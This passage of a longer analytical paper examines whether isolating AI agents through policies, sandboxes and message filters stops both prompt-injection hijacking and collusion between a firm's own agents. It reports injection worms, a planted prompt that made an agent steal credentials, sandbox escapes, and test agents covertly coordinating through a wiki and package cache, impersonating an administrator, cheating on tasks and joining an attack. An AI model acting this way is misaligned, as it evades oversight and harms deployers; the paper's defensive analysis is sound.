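Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first list from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text, and it can propose changes as the work goes on. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that a policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that it allows nothing the old one did not. Any other change needs approval. A logic solver makes this comparison, so an email that fools the model can't silently widen the agent's permissions.

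On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. For this test, Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approved every requested expansion of permissions. When a human reviewed the policies, attack success fell to zero. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to do.

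Progent also remained effective when Narisetty and colleagues tested it on a small open model, but with much greater drawbacks. The share of tasks completed under attack dropped from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the protected agents needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task. The small model both wrote the policies and did the tasks, which may explain some of the drop in completed tasks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand.

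In the four-agent firm, the `pay` rule stops the email agent from determining where money goes, but like any gate on payments, it leaves every link between agents in place.

Progent could also block messages from the coding agent to the payments agent. If agents send messages by calling a tool, Progent blocks these messages unless the coding agent's policy has a rule allowing them. But when Shi and colleagues tested a team of agents, they applied a single policy to a coordinator and six specialists, because all seven worked for the same user. The policy governed the team's interactions with the outside world and stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A firm that copied this setup would get most of the security benefit without restricting any messages inside the team. Shi and colleagues recommend separate policies for agents that belong to different users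 or have very different permissions. An email agent and a payments agent meet the second condition.

Least privilege can sometimes prevent harmful coordination even when the agents remain in contact. Suppose an employee asks the coding agent to fix the date format in a sales report, and its policy lets it edit only the files for that report. It can't raise the payment limit, whatever the payments agent offers in return. This protection disappears when the coding agent's task is to maintain the payment script. Two cooperating agents can do anything that either may do alone, so together they have *A*(*P*₁) ∪ *A*(*P*₂). The firm may have chosen each set carefully without considering what someone could do with both.

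Separate rules work only if the firm's systems can distinguish between its agents. If all four agents log in with one shared account, the payment service can't determine whether a request came from the payments agent or the coding agent. The usual remedy is to give each agent its own identity, with credentials that expire quickly so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, a guideline from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, recommends separate credentials for each type of agent. It also recommends mutual authentication, in which both agents prove their identity before they exchange anything.

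Zero trust extends this to every request. The US standards agency NIST defined it in 2020 as an approach that does not trust a user or machine merely because of its network location or because the organisation owns it. The system decides on access to each resource separately. The payment service therefore refuses the coding agent even though both run on the firm's own network. Together with separate credentials, this prevents the coding agent from directly accessing the firm's money, including by posing as the payments agent.

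Neither measure keeps the two agents from talking. Authentication shows that a message came from the coding agent, but a hijacked coding agent has valid credentials, and so does one proposing a deal. Reliable identities might even make a deal easier, since each agent would know which agent it was dealing with. The firm does get a record of which agent sent each message, which could help it discover the deal afterwards.

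### Limits on which agents can reach each other

The FINOS guideline also recommends a matrix that lists which types of agent may communicate, and filters that pass only authorised kinds of data in authorised formats. The guideline is written for banks and other financial institutions, and the stated aim is to keep one compromised or malfunctioning agent from affecting the rest.

The firm could use such a matrix to remove the three direct links between the email, payments and coding agents, so that each communicates only with the orchestrator. The planted payment order would still get through, because it travelled via the orchestrator, but a filter on what the orchestrator accepts would stop it. If the orchestrator accepts only an invoice number from the email agent, it never receives the new bank details or the claim that the finance director has approved them. If it accepts only a task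 number and a status from the payments agent, that agent can't ask for a higher limit in words. Filters this narrow protect against hijacking and also do most of what an anti-coordination safeguard would do.

However, the orchestrator can no longer handle anything the form has no field for, such as a supplier's question about a late delivery. FINOS acknowledges that firms must balance isolation against agents' need to collaborate. It also suggests that specialised agents could monitor the others when there are too many messages for people to check. Such a monitor would read text from every agent in the firm, so a self-copying injection in any of them could reach it.

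Sandboxes can remove links between agents at a lower level. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs each agent in its own sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate parallel AI agents* (2026), each sandbox has a separate view of the network and refuses all connections by default, so agents on the same machine cannot reach each other. Each sandbox also has its own list of files that the agent may read and write. OpenShell supplies credentials to one sandbox at a time and deletes them when it deletes the sandbox. These are NVIDIA's own statements about its product.

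If the firm ran its agents this way, the coding agent could not open a connection to the payments agent or leave a note in its files, and the email agent could not connect to either of them. But the agents need access to something outside their sandboxes to be useful, and every exception to the default is a possible way for them to communicate. For example, two agents in separate sandboxes may be able to pass information through a code repository they can both access. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) mentions a demonstration called AgentHopper, in which an injection spread among coding assistants through repositories.

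Default network settings matter a great deal because separate sandboxes can share a network. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 publicly documented setups for running and testing agents. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, runs each task in its own container, a common kind of sandbox, but places the containers on the default network of Docker, the software that creates them. The researchers started a small service in one container and read it from another. Three freshly generated strings arrived intact, although the containers shared no folder. When the researchers switched off the receiving container's network, the transfer failed. In another setup, Harbor, each project gets its own network, and the same kind of connection timed out.

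The researchers ran this test without an AI model and supplied the address of the first container. They showed that the path was open, but agents might never have found it. Still, an operator who saw two containers could easily have assumed that the agents inside could not communicate.

### Messages from other agents as untrusted input

Where agents must stay connected, the firm can treat a message from one of its own agents like an email from a stranger. Agents seem to need this protection. Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios in which an agent takes over work that is already going wrong. The agent receives a record of earlier steps, ending in a harmful tool call that has not yet run, and is told only to continue. Across four model setups, agents took the harmful action in 0–5% of ordinary tasks and 40–95% of these takeovers. The takeover rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than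 when the researchers directly asked for the harmful action.

An agent that would refuse a harmful request may therefore carry it out if the task appears to be already under way. The figures probably overstate the danger from ordinary messages, because a model with weakened safeguards wrote the records and each agent saw them as its own history rather than as a suggestion from another agent.

The simplest defence is to mark each message. Lee and Tiwari tagged every agent's reply so that the next agent could distinguish it from a user's request. The tag did not reliably stop infections on its own, but it worked well combined with other defences. Like any marker inside the text, it works only if the model acts on it.

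Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, propose a rule that software outside the model can enforce. Their system keeps a record of every person or agent whose information influenced an action *a*. It allows the action only if

*P*(*u*, *a*) holds for every *u* in that record,

where *P*(*u*, *a*) means that *u* has permission to do *a*. Two agents that act alone can use the union of their permissions, as described above. Under this rule, an action that both have influenced must lie in the intersection.

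The rule would block both halves of the deal over the payment limit. The coding agent may not edit the script at the request of the payments agent, which has no permission to edit it, and the payments agent may not pay for computing capacity at the request of the coding agent, which has no permission to pay bills. The two agents can still discuss the deal, but they can't carry it out. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt designed the system to stop people and agents from gaining powers they lack, and they set aside collusion between parties who both have permission as a separate question. For example, the rule wouldn't stop two payments agents that agreed to approve each other's invoices.

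The rule also severely restricts useful work. Like Biba's integrity rules, it stops an agent that has read a supplier's invoice from paying it, unless the firm finds another way to authorise the payment. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt do not say how many tasks agents would complete under the rule, and their proof assumes that the record includes every influence.

Firms may apply such rules first to agents they do not own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an infection can start with another organisation's agent and reach the deployer by a route it can neither see nor control. A supplier's invoicing agent is an outside source, much like the supplier's email, but the firm's own coding agent doesn't look like one.

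### What stopped a worm

The best evidence on how these measures differ comes from a test on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system with more than 40,000 active installations. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that persuades an agent to copy a text into its own configuration file. The agent reads this file at every start, and the text then makes it run a harmful command and send the text to any agent it meets. The test covered every combination of three delivery methods, three harmful commands and five models, with 50 trials of each, or 2,250 in total. The attack counted as successful if the text was in the file, the command had run and the agent had passed the text on. It succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% for the most resistant model to 84% for the least.

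Written warnings did much less here than in the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues. The strictest safety instructions that the researchers found in public use told agents never to change their own files because a message, web page or add-on told them to. These instructions reduced the attack success rate on four of the models from 65% to 37%. Warnings may have helped less because the attacks here were better disguised. A message about the liberation of AI looks odd in a coding project, whereas a request to add three lines to a startup file looks like routine administration.

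Zhang, Wei and colleagues then tested OpenClaw's own controls. Limiting the agent to a short list of harmless commands, the most familiar form of least privilege, cut the rate at which the harmful command ran from 71% to zero. The share of agents that passed on the worm fell only from 76% to 70%, because the agents still sent messages and wrote to their configuration files through a separate function that the limit did not cover. The researchers call agents that spread the worm without running the harmful command "asymptomatic carriers".

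The sandbox stopped the worm completely at every stage by discarding all file changes at the end of each session, so the worm's text never persisted in the configuration file. It left the channel between the agents open. This makes no difference to a firm worried about worms, but two agents can agree on something within a single session without using a configuration file, and this sandbox would not stop them.

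Premise 2 therefore holds for some forms of isolation but not for many others. A communication matrix and a closed network cut contact between agents, and narrow message filters restrict what agents can tell each other. Command lists, payment rules, separate credentials and disposable file systems limit damage to files and accounts but still let agents communicate. A firm that follows the whole FINOS guideline gets both kinds of protection. A firm that adopts only what it needs against hijacking may well stop after limiting the damage, because in these tests the damage limits prevented nearly all of the firm's own losses.

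## Why deployers isolate agents, and how many do

According to premise 1, losses from hijacking lead most firms to isolate their agents at least enough to limit the damage. But the best-documented reason for isolating an agent is that people can then leave it to work on its own, which has little to do with attackers.

### Fewer requests for approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first asked its user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users approved about 93% of these requests, and that they gave each request less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent can read files and write to its workspace without asking, but has no network access by default. *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reports that the sandbox reduced requests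 by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

This figure counts prompts among the staff of the company that makes the product, and it doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Still, a saving of this kind is easy to believe, and it changes the firm's calculation. Let S be the yearly value of the approvals that a sandbox makes unnecessary. The firm gains from the sandbox if

pL + S > V,

where p is now the yearly probability of a hijack that the sandbox would make harmless, L is what that hijack would have cost the firm, and V is the value of the work that the sandbox prevents. If S is large, a firm will sandbox its coding agent even if it thinks hijacking unlikely.

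S gives deployers much less reason to cut the links between agents. Cutting the link between the coding agent and the payments agent saves approvals only if the firm was making someone approve their messages.

Firms can also get the same freedom without a sandbox. Anthropic offers an "auto mode", in which a model decides which actions to allow. By Anthropic's figures, it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that overstep the agent's task. Anthropic presents it as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement, but a user in a hurry could rely on it alone. Other users stop checking. Experienced users let Claude Code approve its own actions about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupt it more often while it works. For someone who has already stopped reading the requests, S is close to zero.

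### Theft, customers and insurance

Under premise 1, deployers isolate agents to prevent theft, and a test at Anthropic shows why a firm can't leave this to the model. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, nothing marked them as suspicious to the model. Anthropic concludes that only limits outside the model would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing connection and keeping the credentials where the agent cannot read them.

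A second case involved Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. It ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The machine allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give the agent an attacker's access key and have it upload the user's documents to the attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic now rejects any key except the one it issued to the virtual machine.

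Both cases gave Anthropic a strong private incentive to isolate its agents more tightly, but the remedies control what leaves the company. A firm that learned only from such cases would watch its outgoing connections closely and might never check what its agents send to one another.

Customers also give deployers a reason to isolate agents. NIST asked for comments on agent security in early 2026, and *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that security concerns are a barrier to adopting agents. Isolating agents should therefore help a company sell them. However, some customers also want to see what the agent is doing. Corporate security teams asked Anthropic why their monitoring software couldn't look inside Cowork's virtual machine. The isolation that confined the agent also blocked the monitoring software.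 Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

Auditors don't seem to require agent products to have a publicly documented sandbox. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agent products. Twenty-five had a documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, the security certificates that corporate buyers commonly ask for. Only nine had a documented sandbox or virtual machine, so at least sixteen listed a compliance standard but neither form of isolation. Some of those sixteen may have had a sandbox that their makers never described publicly.

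There is very little evidence on insurance. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) refers to a wave of insurance exclusions. If an insurer excludes losses caused by agents, the firm bears them itself, so L rises and isolation becomes more attractive. A lower premium for firms that isolate their agents would be a more direct incentive, but we can only guess whether insurers offer one.

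### How many agents run in isolation

Adoption figures tend to merge three questions: whether an agent runs in any kind of sandbox, whether each agent has its own permissions, and whether anything limits contact between agents. The firm with four agents could sandbox each one and give it its own permissions, but still let all four write to one another freely.

The best count for the first question comes from Staufer and colleagues, who recorded what makers had published about 30 general-purpose agents on the market by the end of 2025. Nine had a documented sandbox or virtual machine, mainly programming tools and agents that operate a web browser, and another nine had no documented protections. Of the 13 products for automating business processes, which are closest to the four-agent firm, 7 had documented protective settings that the customer could switch on but no documented sandbox or other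 containment.

The closest figure for the second question is that eight products, mostly aimed at consumers, limited what the agent's tools could do. Those limits apply to a single agent, so the figure doesn't show whether the same deployer's agents have different permissions. The index's findings include no figure for the third question, but they do show that six products supported Agent2Agent, a common standard for messages between agents that makes contact easier. All six were business platforms, the kind of product with the least documented containment.

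Nine out of 30 is probably too low, since Staufer and colleagues did not test the products and a maker may isolate an agent without writing about it. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. However, a maker whose customers worry about security has good reason to mention a sandbox. Users may also leave a product's sandbox off. When Anthropic introduced the sandbox in Claude Code, users had to type a command to turn it on.

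The index also leaves out single-purpose agents, such as coding agents, and agents that firms build for their own use. It is nearly a year old, and the AI Agent Index website still showed the 2025 edition in June 2026.

One entry, for Perplexity's browser agent Comet, counts directly against premise 1. Comet acts on websites with few chances for the user to step in. Security researchers found several ways to hijack it in 2025, including one that extracted data from connected services. If the threat of theft were enough to make companies isolate their agents, Comet should have been among the first to have a sandbox, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandbox or other containment beyond defences against prompt injection. However, data theft would mostly harm users rather than Perplexity, which sells the agent.

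A newer review covers more agents but tests how they respond to a hostile document, not whether they are isolated. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports that in this June review, called AIRQ, only 11% of 100 agents in commercial use survived a single such document. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer were the most exposed. Roughly the same kinds of agent most often had a sandbox in the index, which suggests either that the sandboxes were weak or that the reviewers counted an agent as failing once it obeyed the document, even if a sandbox then contained the damage. Either way, hijacking is still easy, so p is high, but the result is a poor guide to how many firms isolate their agents.

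Sandboxes also differ so much that counting them is of limited use. Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, argues that the real problem is that nobody can tell a good sandbox from a bad one. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not cover the agent's file tools or the add-on programs that give it more tools, all of which run directly on the user's machine. Other setups in the same documentation put the whole agent inside the sandbox. A survey that asked firms whether they sandbox their agents would count both kinds of setup the same way.

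The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, and 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and Staufer and colleagues, who cite the survey, warn that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. The question was about use, so the result doesn't show how many of those companies had isolated their agents.

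### What four developers build

The large developers describe their designs in much more detail than the index could record. Google's agent for the Chrome browser loosely follows the dual-model designs. Its planner reads web pages, so a page can hijack it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the critic, which sees only a description of each proposed action and can veto it. Because the critic never reads the page, planted text can't reach it directly.

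Chrome's design also has two lists of websites for each task, one that the agent may read and one on which it may also click and type. The first release used only the second list, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected users' tasks before tightening them. The browser tries to get the user's consent before the agent makes a purchase or sends a message. Google Cloud offers the critic and the website limits to business customers too. These measures restrict which sites an agent can access, and they would restrict contact with another agent only if that contact went through a site that isn't on the list.

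Anthropic's Cowork shows how isolation can loosen once people use a product. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the product was useless and the agent couldn't help find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop out of the machine and left inside only the code that the agent runs. It also moved out the programs that connect the agent to tools on the user's computer, partly because some of them had to reach other software there. Anthropic judges that moving the loop had little effect on security, and it may well be right, but it made the change for convenience, which is V in its calculation.

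*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes OpenAI's strictest option, a setting that turns off Agent Mode, live web access and live connections to other services. OpenAI introduced it for companies in February and extended it to personal accounts in June, while advising that it is "not necessary for most users". The ordinary ChatGPT agent is still partly isolated. According to Staufer and colleagues, it runs on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with limited network access. OpenAI apparently expects most customers to prefer a connected agent with some risk to a safer one that can do less.

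Meta published a rule of thumb for anyone who builds agents. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Unless a human or some other reliable check supervises it, an agent should be able to do at most two of these three things within one session: read text from strangers, access private data, and send data out. If it can do all three, a stranger can write text that makes the agent send out private data.

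The rule covers one agent at a time, so a firm can follow it and still defeat its purpose. Suppose the email agent handles each message separately and can't see older mail, so it has only A and C, while the payments agent has B and C. Each agent complies with the rule, but if the email agent can send tasks to the payments agent, the two together have all three properties. The firm would notice the problem only if it counted the email agent's messages to the payments agent as untrustworthy input.

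One of Meta's hypothetical examples is a coding agent that works on a company's internal systems with as little human intervention as possible. It has B and C, so the company has to keep untrustworthy material away from it, and Meta suggests filtering everything it reads by author. In the four-agent firm, this filter should catch a stranger's invoice that the email agent passes on, since the stranger is still its author. It would probably let through the payments agent's own request for a higher limit, because most firms would list their own agents as trusted authors.

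### Official guidance, and who supplies the evidence

National cyber agencies ask for more than most of these products provide. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, released it on 1 May. The document advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A firm that followed this advice would not have a payments agent.

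The guidance also contains the clearest official case for separating agents from each other. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a scheduling add-on in a customer-support agent. The system checked permissions only at startup, so the attacker can use functions that should need fresh approval. Because little separates the agents, the attacker can then move on to the ones that handle billing and refunds. In another scenario, other agents come to rely on a procurement agent and trust whatever it does, so whoever controls it can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm. The agencies also mention that interactions between agents can lead to risky outcomes by themselves, but both scenarios begin with an outside attacker.

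These scenarios are invented, and the document gives advice without showing how many firms follow it. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) noted in January that organisations had begun to apply least privilege and zero trust to agents, which suggests that adoption is at an early stage.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for business customers, also recommends a distinct identity for each agent and short-lived credentials for each task. In its example, an invoice agent finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and renews it to keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a contract. Permissions for each agent would not prevent this unless the firm also tied them to the task.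 The guide adds that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for the outcome, and that controls which get in the way of legitimate work can drive users to tools with less oversight. A firm with a strict isolation policy could therefore still have staff who run unapproved agents outside it.

Much of the support for isolation comes from companies that profit from it. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the responses to NIST, found that the most frequently recommended set of controls combined least privilege, sandboxing and supervision of running agents. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, was among the companies that recommended this set. Okta, which sells identity management, wanted agents to have their own identities. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for virtual machines in particular. These companies may be right,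 since security vendors often know a lot about attacks, but their recommendations are not evidence that deployers agree, let alone that deployers have adopted these controls.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell the products whose isolation they describe. Staufer and colleagues are academics with nothing to sell, but their figures come largely from what the makers publish. Sellers usually exaggerate their protections, so the low counts are probably more believable than the high ones.

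Independent evidence is scarcest on contact between agents. The Next Web's *Why the next AI safety problem is the conversation between models*, from June 2026, profiles Bar Mazuz, whose team built small virtual machines with a single narrow exit. Another agent inspects every outgoing message for hidden instructions or data. Mazuz wants to guard against both planted text and agents that may themselves be deceptive, so the design serves both goals that the argument from self-interest is meant to connect. NVIDIA's OpenShell also limits contact, refusing connections between sandboxes by default. Both accounts come from the people who built the products. These examples show that firms can get limits on contact if they want them, but not how many firms do.

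### Inside the AI developers

AI developers also deploy agents themselves, often with more access than a customer would allow. They know the risks better than other deployers do, so premise 1 should be most likely to hold for them.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to reconstruct how a typical developer controls its internal coding agents. They assume that at least some of the agents run under restrictions, but not that the restrictions are comprehensive. The documents describe mechanisms such as access controls, lists of permitted commands and sandboxes, but don't disclose who writes the rules that these mechanisms enforce. Reviewers check each change to the code separately, so nobody may notice if many small exceptions add up to a much looser policy. Carlucci and colleagues also found a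 named authority that can widen an agent's deployment but none that can narrow it. They stress that the company may have people with these duties whom it hasn't disclosed.

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused outright a year earlier. It explained that as agents do work that once took a person or a team, restricting them means giving up more. That explanation poses a problem for premise 4. Anthropic has responded by putting a lot of engineering into containing the damage an agent could do.

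Anthropic's internal containment has gaps. After the phishing test, the researchers posted the successful prompt in a company Slack channel to discuss it, and a colleague pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The company added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt. Like a shared code repository, Slack connects agents that run in separate sandboxes.

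OpenAI had a more serious failure of this kind. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together, so whatever isolation they had did not stop them from communicating. They also impersonated the wiki's administrator by using an account name in which a Cyrillic letter replaced a nearly identical Latin one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public.

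Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and warns that more capable models are better at finding ways around restrictions. A developer that has observed such an escape has a reason to strengthen its sandboxes even if no outsider tries to hijack its agents.

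## Where outside attackers and colluding agents call for different defences

A sandbox confines an agent whether an attacker's text or the agent's own plan prompts it to try to escape. Many other defences work only against the adversary their designers had in mind. In a threat model, security engineers specify who the adversary is, what it controls, what the defender trusts and what counts as failure. Defences against prompt injection and safeguards against collusion need threat models that differ on all four points.

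### Two threat models

In the standard threat model that Narisetty and colleagues describe, the attacker writes the text in at least one source that the agent reads. The attacker knows how the defence works and can keep revising the text, but can't alter the model or the enforcement software. Other papers set nearly the same limits on the attacker. In Dongol's paper, the attacker can't control the plan, the monitor or the trusted inputs. In *AttriGuard* (2026), which describes another injection defence, the attacker can't change the user's request, the developer's instructions or the model's weights.

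Colluding agents already have most of what these attackers lack:

| | Prompt injection | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A person outside the firm | Two or more of the firm's own agents |
| What it controls | Text that an agent reads | The agents' plans, their messages and every tool they may use |
| What the defender trusts | The user, the planner and the enforcement software | The user, and only such enforcement software as the agents can't change |
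| Failure | An action or leak that the attacker caused | A joint result that the people responsible do not want, even if the rules allowed every step |

Failure is harder to define for collusion than for hijacking. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, collusion.wiki's analysis of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, defines collusion as cooperation that helps agents do better at their task by means their developers never intended. A monitor can't check for this the way it can check an account number against a register, because it has no record of what developers intended.

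The two models differ most over the planner, and one recent design narrows that gap. *Trident* (2026) adds a third model to the dual-model design, to write the rules for each task from trusted inputs alone. An ordinary program, the monitor, checks everything the three models produce, and the security proofs hold however badly the models behave. The planner can learn about an email only through answers from a fixed list, such as yes or no. The monitor charges the bits in each answer to a budget β, and charges signals such as a refused call to a second budget σ. With the trusted inputs and the models' randomness held fixed, an attacker can then choose among at most

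2^(β+σ)

courses of action. If the budgets add up to three bits, there are eight.

This limits what an attacker can do through text. If the planner itself has a harmful aim, the remaining safeguard is the root policy, which an administrator wrote in advance and no agent can change. Every call must satisfy it. But the design covers one agent at a time, and two agents could each satisfy their root policies while doing damage together.

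### Where the intention comes from

Harmful intent may come from a person, from the agents or from both. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trace the agents' own intent to what a model has learned or to a badly designed reward. When intent comes from both, a person sets a broad goal and the agents decide how to pursue it. Possible remedies include access controls for users, redesigned rewards, monitoring of learned behaviour and limits on what agents may delegate.

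Labels that show where data came from work well against outside attackers but poorly against colluding agents, because the harmful aim has a different source in each case. An outsider who wants €40,000 has to put that aim into text, so a label showing where the text came from also marks the aim. When the payments agent asks for a higher payment limit, the aim arose inside the firm, and the label correctly shows that the message came from one of the firm's own agents.

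The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that the source of intent can also differ from one agent to the next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces how the attack began. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires them to break into software through a specified flaw. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, and agents given these tasks often looked for ways to cheat. One of them set up the main message board. Agents that later found the board received requests and assignments from the others, which they may have taken for instructions. The agent that started the board formed the intent itself, while later arrivals received it in a message, much as they would in a prompt injection, except that the message came from another agent instead of an outsider.

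### Safe agents that are unsafe together

Agents that pass every test alone can still be unsafe together. Spera (2026) gives a small proof of this in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. Let *A* be a set of capabilities, and let a rule *S* → *T* mean that whoever has everything in *S* can also obtain *T*. The closure cl(*A*) is everything reachable from *A* by applying the rules until nothing new appears.

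In the four-agent firm, let *u*₁ be the ability to edit the payment script, *u*₂ the ability to send payments through it, and *f* the ability to pay more than €50,000 without human review. The rule is {*u*₁, *u*₂} → {*f*}, so

cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, but cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}.

A reviewer who examines the coding agent and the payments agent separately will not find *f*. Adding up two agents' permissions can therefore understate what they can do together.

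Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Spera's contribution is a method that can quickly check a whole system once someone has written down the rules. Rules with several conditions seem to be common in ordinary work, since 42.6% of 900 recorded runs with several tools contained at least one. But a reviewer who has not noticed that editing the script affects the limit will leave that rule out. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) makes the same point about skills, the add-on packages that give agents new abilities. If two skills are each safe alone, checking them separately will miss any harm from combining them.

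The check doesn't depend on intent, so a firm could run it even if hijacking were its only concern. An outsider who hijacked both agents could also reach *f*.

### Four cases in one firm

In the planted invoice case with one hijacked agent, security isolation can block the theft because the attacker has only one way in. *Trident* describes a nearly identical case, in which an email from a caterer contains new bank details. The monitor takes the account number from the firm's vendor records, so the email can influence only which known vendor gets the money. No trusted record gives the amount, so the policy caps each payment. It also limits the number of payments, because a check on individual calls would allow several payments that are each under the cap but together exceed it. On 45 tasks in which the agent has to read outside text to know what to do, *Trident* reports completion rates of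 54% to 74% under attack, depending on the model. None of the tested attacks succeeded when a human answered the system's approval requests.

When planted text spreads from one agent to another, isolation still works if it covers every route. A firm that filters only outside email will miss planted text that arrives from inside the firm. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) cites evidence that models that resist an injection when they receive it directly will follow the same instructions when another agent passes them on. The threat model in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* therefore gives each agent a list of the agents that may send it messages. A firm that uses these lists to stop infections can also use them to keep the coding agent from writing to the payments agent, so this is where defences against hijacking and collusion overlap most.

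Attacks can reach agents through files as well as messages. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes an attack that spread between different agent systems through stored files, and warns that letting an agent read a file can be more dangerous than letting it write one. Several agents may also read the same poisoned document. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested teams of agents that answer medical questions together. In one team running on Meta's Llama model, most agents agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and almost two thirds with one. Under attack, that wrong answer was almost always the one the attacker wanted. Cutting the links between these agents would have made little difference, because each had read the planted text directly.

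In the deal over the payment limit, two agents cooperate without being asked, and each stays within its permissions, so least privilege does not block the deal. Labels do not block it if the firm trusts messages from its own agents, and a filter for planted instructions does not catch it because no instructions were planted. Closing the connection between the two agents would block it, as would a filter that lets through too little for them to bargain, but the firm needs a reason to do either.

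OpenAI tried to close the connections between its test agents. About 1,200 of them communicated anyway by creating directories in the cache of a shared package server, which took only the permissions they needed to install software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents on the German wiki, which collusion.wiki believes were a separate group, could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it. They found a way to write using their read access and left about 18,000 posts. In these incidents, the cooperation began with ordinary permissions and without an outside attacker, but they are not pure examples of the raised-limit case because the agents at Hugging Face went on to use stolen credentials.

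The agents also cooperated more than one would expect given their separate tasks. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of success, because the results would help the others. A firm therefore can't assume that its payments agent will refuse a deal that does nothing for its own task.

OpenAI's response treats messages from other agents partly as a form of injection. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that new training environments will teach models to distrust instructions from other agents outside approved channels. This could make it harder for an agent to recruit others, but it would do less to stop an agent from starting a scheme and nothing to stop agents from making a deal over an approved channel. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think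 better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

In the last case, the orchestrator misdirects the agents it commands. It tells the coding agent to raise the limit as routine maintenance, then tells the payments agent to pay for computing capacity that nobody ordered. Each agent receives a proper instruction from the agent authorised to give it. Security isolation does not block this and may make it easier, because if all messages go through the orchestrator, the coding agent and the payments agent cannot compare what it told them.

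Only rules that the orchestrator can't change would help. Under *Trident*'s design, an administrator could set the €50,000 limit and the list of vendors in the root policy, and a separate model would narrow the permissions to what the user's request needs. These rules would block the bill for computing capacity if the request was to answer a supplier's question, but might allow it if the request was to keep the firm's systems running and the provider was on the list.

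A firm that removed its official orchestrator could still have an unofficial one. In the Hugging Face incident, a test agent whose name began with PHASEONE became a key coordinator, as the designated successor to the agent that had started the main message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents they sampled at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters to find agents that had little budget left and persuade them to risk their own tasks.

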